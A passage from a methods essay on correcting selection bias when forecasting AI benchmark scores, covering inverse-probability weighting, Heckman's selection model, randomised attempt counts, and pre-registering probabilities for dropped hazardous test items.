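Inverse-probability weighting weights each kept item by the inverse of its chance of being kept. It can't correct for the loss of items that no small model solved, because the usual selection rule never keeps them.

Very small chances are almost as bad. Suppose 200 hard items each have a 0.5% chance of passing the filter. On average, one passes and counts 200 times, which gives the group its correct weight. But there is a 37% chance that none pass, so the corrected score leaves out the whole group, and a 26% chance that two or more pass, so the group counts for at least twice its real size. Bjelac and colleagues found in simulations that standard methods based on such weights can be highly sensitive to tuning. Their method is more stable because it learns the weights directly.

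Some methods assume a minimum chance of selection. *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* (2019) calls it "often reasonable" to assume limits on each person's chance of entering a sample, and uses those limits to calculate a range of possible values. That assumption may hold for volunteers in a health study, but it is false for a filter that drops every unsolved item, because those items have no chance of selection.

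Weighting also can't correct for unrecorded influences, even if every item has a good chance of being kept. Economists developed a different correction for that problem.

### Heckman's selection model

Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, applied his method to women's labour supply. Wages are visible only for women who have jobs, and the unrecorded reasons why a woman works may also affect what she could earn. His model has one equation for selection and another for the outcome. For test items, they would be

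keep item i if w_i·γ + u_i > 0

y_i = f(x_i) + ε_i

Here y_i is a large model's score on the item, w_i and x_i are recorded features such as subject and length, and γ is now a set of weights on the features in w_i. The terms u_i and ε_i stand for everything unrecorded. Heckman's simple estimator assumes that both are normally distributed, with correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, the unrecorded influences on selection are uncorrelated with those on the score, and the recorded features are enough to correct the bias.

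If ρ isn't zero, the average score on kept items is

f(x_i) + ρσλ(w_i·γ)

where σ is the standard deviation of ε. The function λ, the inverse Mills ratio, is the height of the normal curve at w_i·γ divided by the probability of keeping the item. The term ρσλ is the bias. Take ρ = 0.5 and σ = 20 points:

| Chance of keeping the item | λ | Bias among kept items |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.06 | 0.6 points |
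| 84% | 0.29 | 2.9 points |
| 50% | 0.80 | 8.0 points |
| 16% | 1.53 | 15.3 points |

An item that was likely to stay in is nearly typical of its kind, because it didn't need an unrecorded advantage to do so. An item with only a 16% chance probably stayed in because of such an advantage, which also raises the large model's score on it. To correct for this, the analyst estimates each item's chance of staying in, uses it to calculate λ, and includes λ in an ordinary regression for the score. Predicting scores without the λ term then removes the bias.

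λ is hard to separate from f(x) when the same features determine both. Items that are less likely to stay in then also differ in the features that determine f(x), and the analyst can tell the two effects apart only by relying on the assumed shape of the normal curve. The analyst therefore needs a variable that affects selection but not the outcome. Suppose two groups of items are equally hard, but for an unrelated reason items in the first have a 50% chance of staying in and items in the second have an 84% chance. The kept items average 38.0% in the first group and 32.9% in the second. Dividing the 5.1-point difference by the difference in λ, 0.51, gives ρσ = 10 points. The bias in the first group is 0.80 × 10, or 8 points, so the true average is 30%.

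Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, shows how much depends on that variable. Howe generated artificial data with a strong hidden link between selection and outcome (ρ = 0.9), then checked how often intervals that should have contained 90% of the true values did so where selection was unlikely:

| Method | Values inside the 90% intervals | Bias of the average prediction |
|---|---|---|
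| No correction | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Weighting with the exact selection probabilities | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Heckman's correction, with a suitable variable | 88.9% | 0.002 |
| Heckman's correction, without one | 40.3% | 0.778 |

The bias is large compared with the outcomes' random variation, which had a standard deviation of 0.5. Weighting made the results worse even though Howe supplied the exact probabilities, because it gave the most weight to the cases that had needed the most luck to be included. Another version of Heckman's method, which fits both equations at once, reached 84.7% without a suitable variable, but only because its intervals were wide. Its average prediction was still off by 0.582.

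In the same July 2026 study, Howe tried the model on real AI benchmarks. Researchers choose which test results to report, so a public table of results is a selected sample. Howe took tables from the website Papers with Code and modelled both the scores and the choice to report them, with no variable that affected only the choice. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation ρ between the hidden reasons for reporting a result and the hidden reasons for a good score was exactly 1 or −1. Estimates at these limits are a sign that the data could not determine ρ. The other estimates were not much more helpful, and included 0.87 for one pair of image-recognition tests and −0.90 for machine translation.

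Howe presents this as a warning, not an estimate of reporting bias, and suggests conference page limits and dataset release dates as possible variables. The study concerns results that researchers left unpublished, not items that a forecaster drops, but a forecaster would also lack a suitable variable.

To use Heckman's model, a forecaster would also need scores from a large model. The target model has no scores before it is trained, but an existing large model could stand in for it. The forecaster would also have to leave the small-model scores out of the recorded features, because an automatic filter selects items using only those scores. Item difficulty would then be the hidden influence on both an item's selection and the large model's score on it.

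### Randomising the number of attempts

Howe points out that randomness in how people collect data can supply the missing variable. A developer could therefore randomly assign how many attempts the small models get at each item, which no published forecast seems to have tried. More attempts make an item more likely to stay in the forecast, but they can't change whether a large model solves it. The number of attempts therefore meets Heckman's requirement if the outcome is a large model's actual score, but not if the outcome is a forecast fitted to the small models' results, because more attempts also change those results.

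This would be most useful when running the larger number of attempts on every item would take too much compute. Suppose small models solve 600 of 1,000 items in 100 attempts each. The developer picks 40 of the other 400 at random, gives each one 10,000 more attempts, and sees at least one success on 12 of them. Each sampled item represents ten, so about 120 of the 400 would be solved at least once with 10,000 more attempts each, with a standard error of about 28. This takes 400,000 extra attempts, compared with 4 million for testing all 400 items.

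Weighting works here without a normal curve because the developer chose the 40 items at random, so each of the 400 had a 10% chance of getting the extra attempts. If the developer can also forecast the 12 items, which would require successes at several model sizes, the worst-case range for the whole test shrinks from 40 points to about 28, ignoring sampling error.

About 280 items would remain unsolved. Heckman's model could extrapolate to them from the difference between the items with few attempts and those with many, but the result would depend on the far tail of the normal curve. Pass rates don't follow a normal curve, since many are at or near 0% or 100%.

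The developer could also use such a variable without the normal curve, by finding where the ranges from different groups overlap. In an example from Manski, separate data on three doctors' patients put the survival rate at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If all three doctors have similar patients, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. With random numbers of attempts, though, the range from the items with more attempts always lies inside the range from those with fewer, apart from chance, so combining the ranges doesn't narrow it further.

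Randomising attempts therefore seems to be a way to recover some hard items with little compute, but not the hardest ones. If the developer has enough compute to run 10,000 attempts on every item in the test, it should do that instead of randomising.

### A correction next to its bound

A correction can look more reassuring than it should, as *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) shows. The paper tests whether 16 language models recognise their weak subjects and act on that knowledge. It measures how often models went ahead on their own in a weak subject and got the answer wrong, and how much that rate fell when an outside program limited what they could do alone.

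Failed calls to the models' servers left 28% of the results in this experiment missing, and Wang's checks showed that the gaps were not completely random. Wang therefore calculated the fall in several ways:

| Treatment of the missing results | Fall in the rate of confident mistakes |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 72.9% |
| Leave them out and reweight the rest | 72.9% |
| Count them as wrong answers | 55.5% |
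| Let the gaps depend moderately on the missing results | 12.3% to 77.8% |

Weighting corrects only for recorded differences, such as which model or subject a result came from, so the agreement between the first two figures doesn't show that the missing results made no difference. The two figures would agree just as well if the servers had failed mostly on results that would have weakened the finding. The last row allows for that possibility. The outside program still helps everywhere in the range, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

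Wang was right to publish all four figures, and forecasters should do the same. A forecaster who reports "58%, after correction" should put the worst-case range next to it, so readers can see how much of the precision comes from the correction. Forecasters have even more reason to do this than Wang did, because a filter can remove every item of one kind, while server failures affect many kinds of results.

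### What to publish with a forecast

None of these methods can say whether the target will solve a particular dropped item. What a developer can do is make a separate forecast for those items and check it later. The record might look like this, with invented entries:

| Dropped item | Reason for dropping it | Hazardous? | Probability registered before training | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
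| Write a working exploit for a known flaw | No success in 10,000 attempts | Yes | 30% | Solved |
| Take over a small simulated network | No success in 50 attempts | Yes | 10% | Not solved |
| Prove a competition-level theorem | No success in 10,000 attempts | No | 20% | Not solved |
| Answer a question with a misprint | Scores fell with model size | No | 2% | Not solved |

The developer would list every dropped item, and someone who understands the subject would flag the hazardous ones. Reading the items would take minutes for the 15 problems missing from OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast, but much longer for the roughly 3,000 that ByteDance dropped from BBH. For a large test, the developer could give each hazardous item its own probability and forecast the others in groups.

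Each probability needs a definition of success, such as solving the item at least once in ten attempts with a fixed token limit. The developer should also register the probability that the target solves at least one hazardous item. Readers can't calculate this from the separate probabilities, because the items may depend on the same skill. The probabilities could come from hints, difficulty models, anchor models or expert judgement. A developer with little evidence can register a vague 30%, which is more informative than leaving the item out, since readers tend to treat a missing item as having zero probability.

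After training, the developer tests the model on the dropped items and scores the forecast. A simple score is the average squared gap between each probability and the result, counting a solved item as 1 and an unsolved one as 0. Lower is better. For the four items above, the score is (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.0004)/4, or about 0.14. Giving every item a probability of zero would have scored 0.25, and so would giving every item 50%. The test should use a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal would count as a failure.

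Results from one model aren't enough to judge a forecaster. Suppose a developer gives each of 15 dropped items a 10% chance of being solved, and the target model solves five. If the items are independent, five or more successes would happen only about 1% of the time, so the probabilities were probably too low. If all the items depend on one skill, the target would solve all 15 together 10% of the time, so many successes would be much weaker evidence that the probabilities were too low. Results from several generations of models would show more clearly whether the developer tends to underestimate the chance of solving dropped items.

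Publishing the full list could help attackers by showing them which dangerous tasks to try on the next model. The developer could instead give the list to an outside evaluator before training starts and publish only the number of hazardous items and the overall probability. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. Outsiders could later confirm that the developer had not removed an item or revised a probability after seeing the results.
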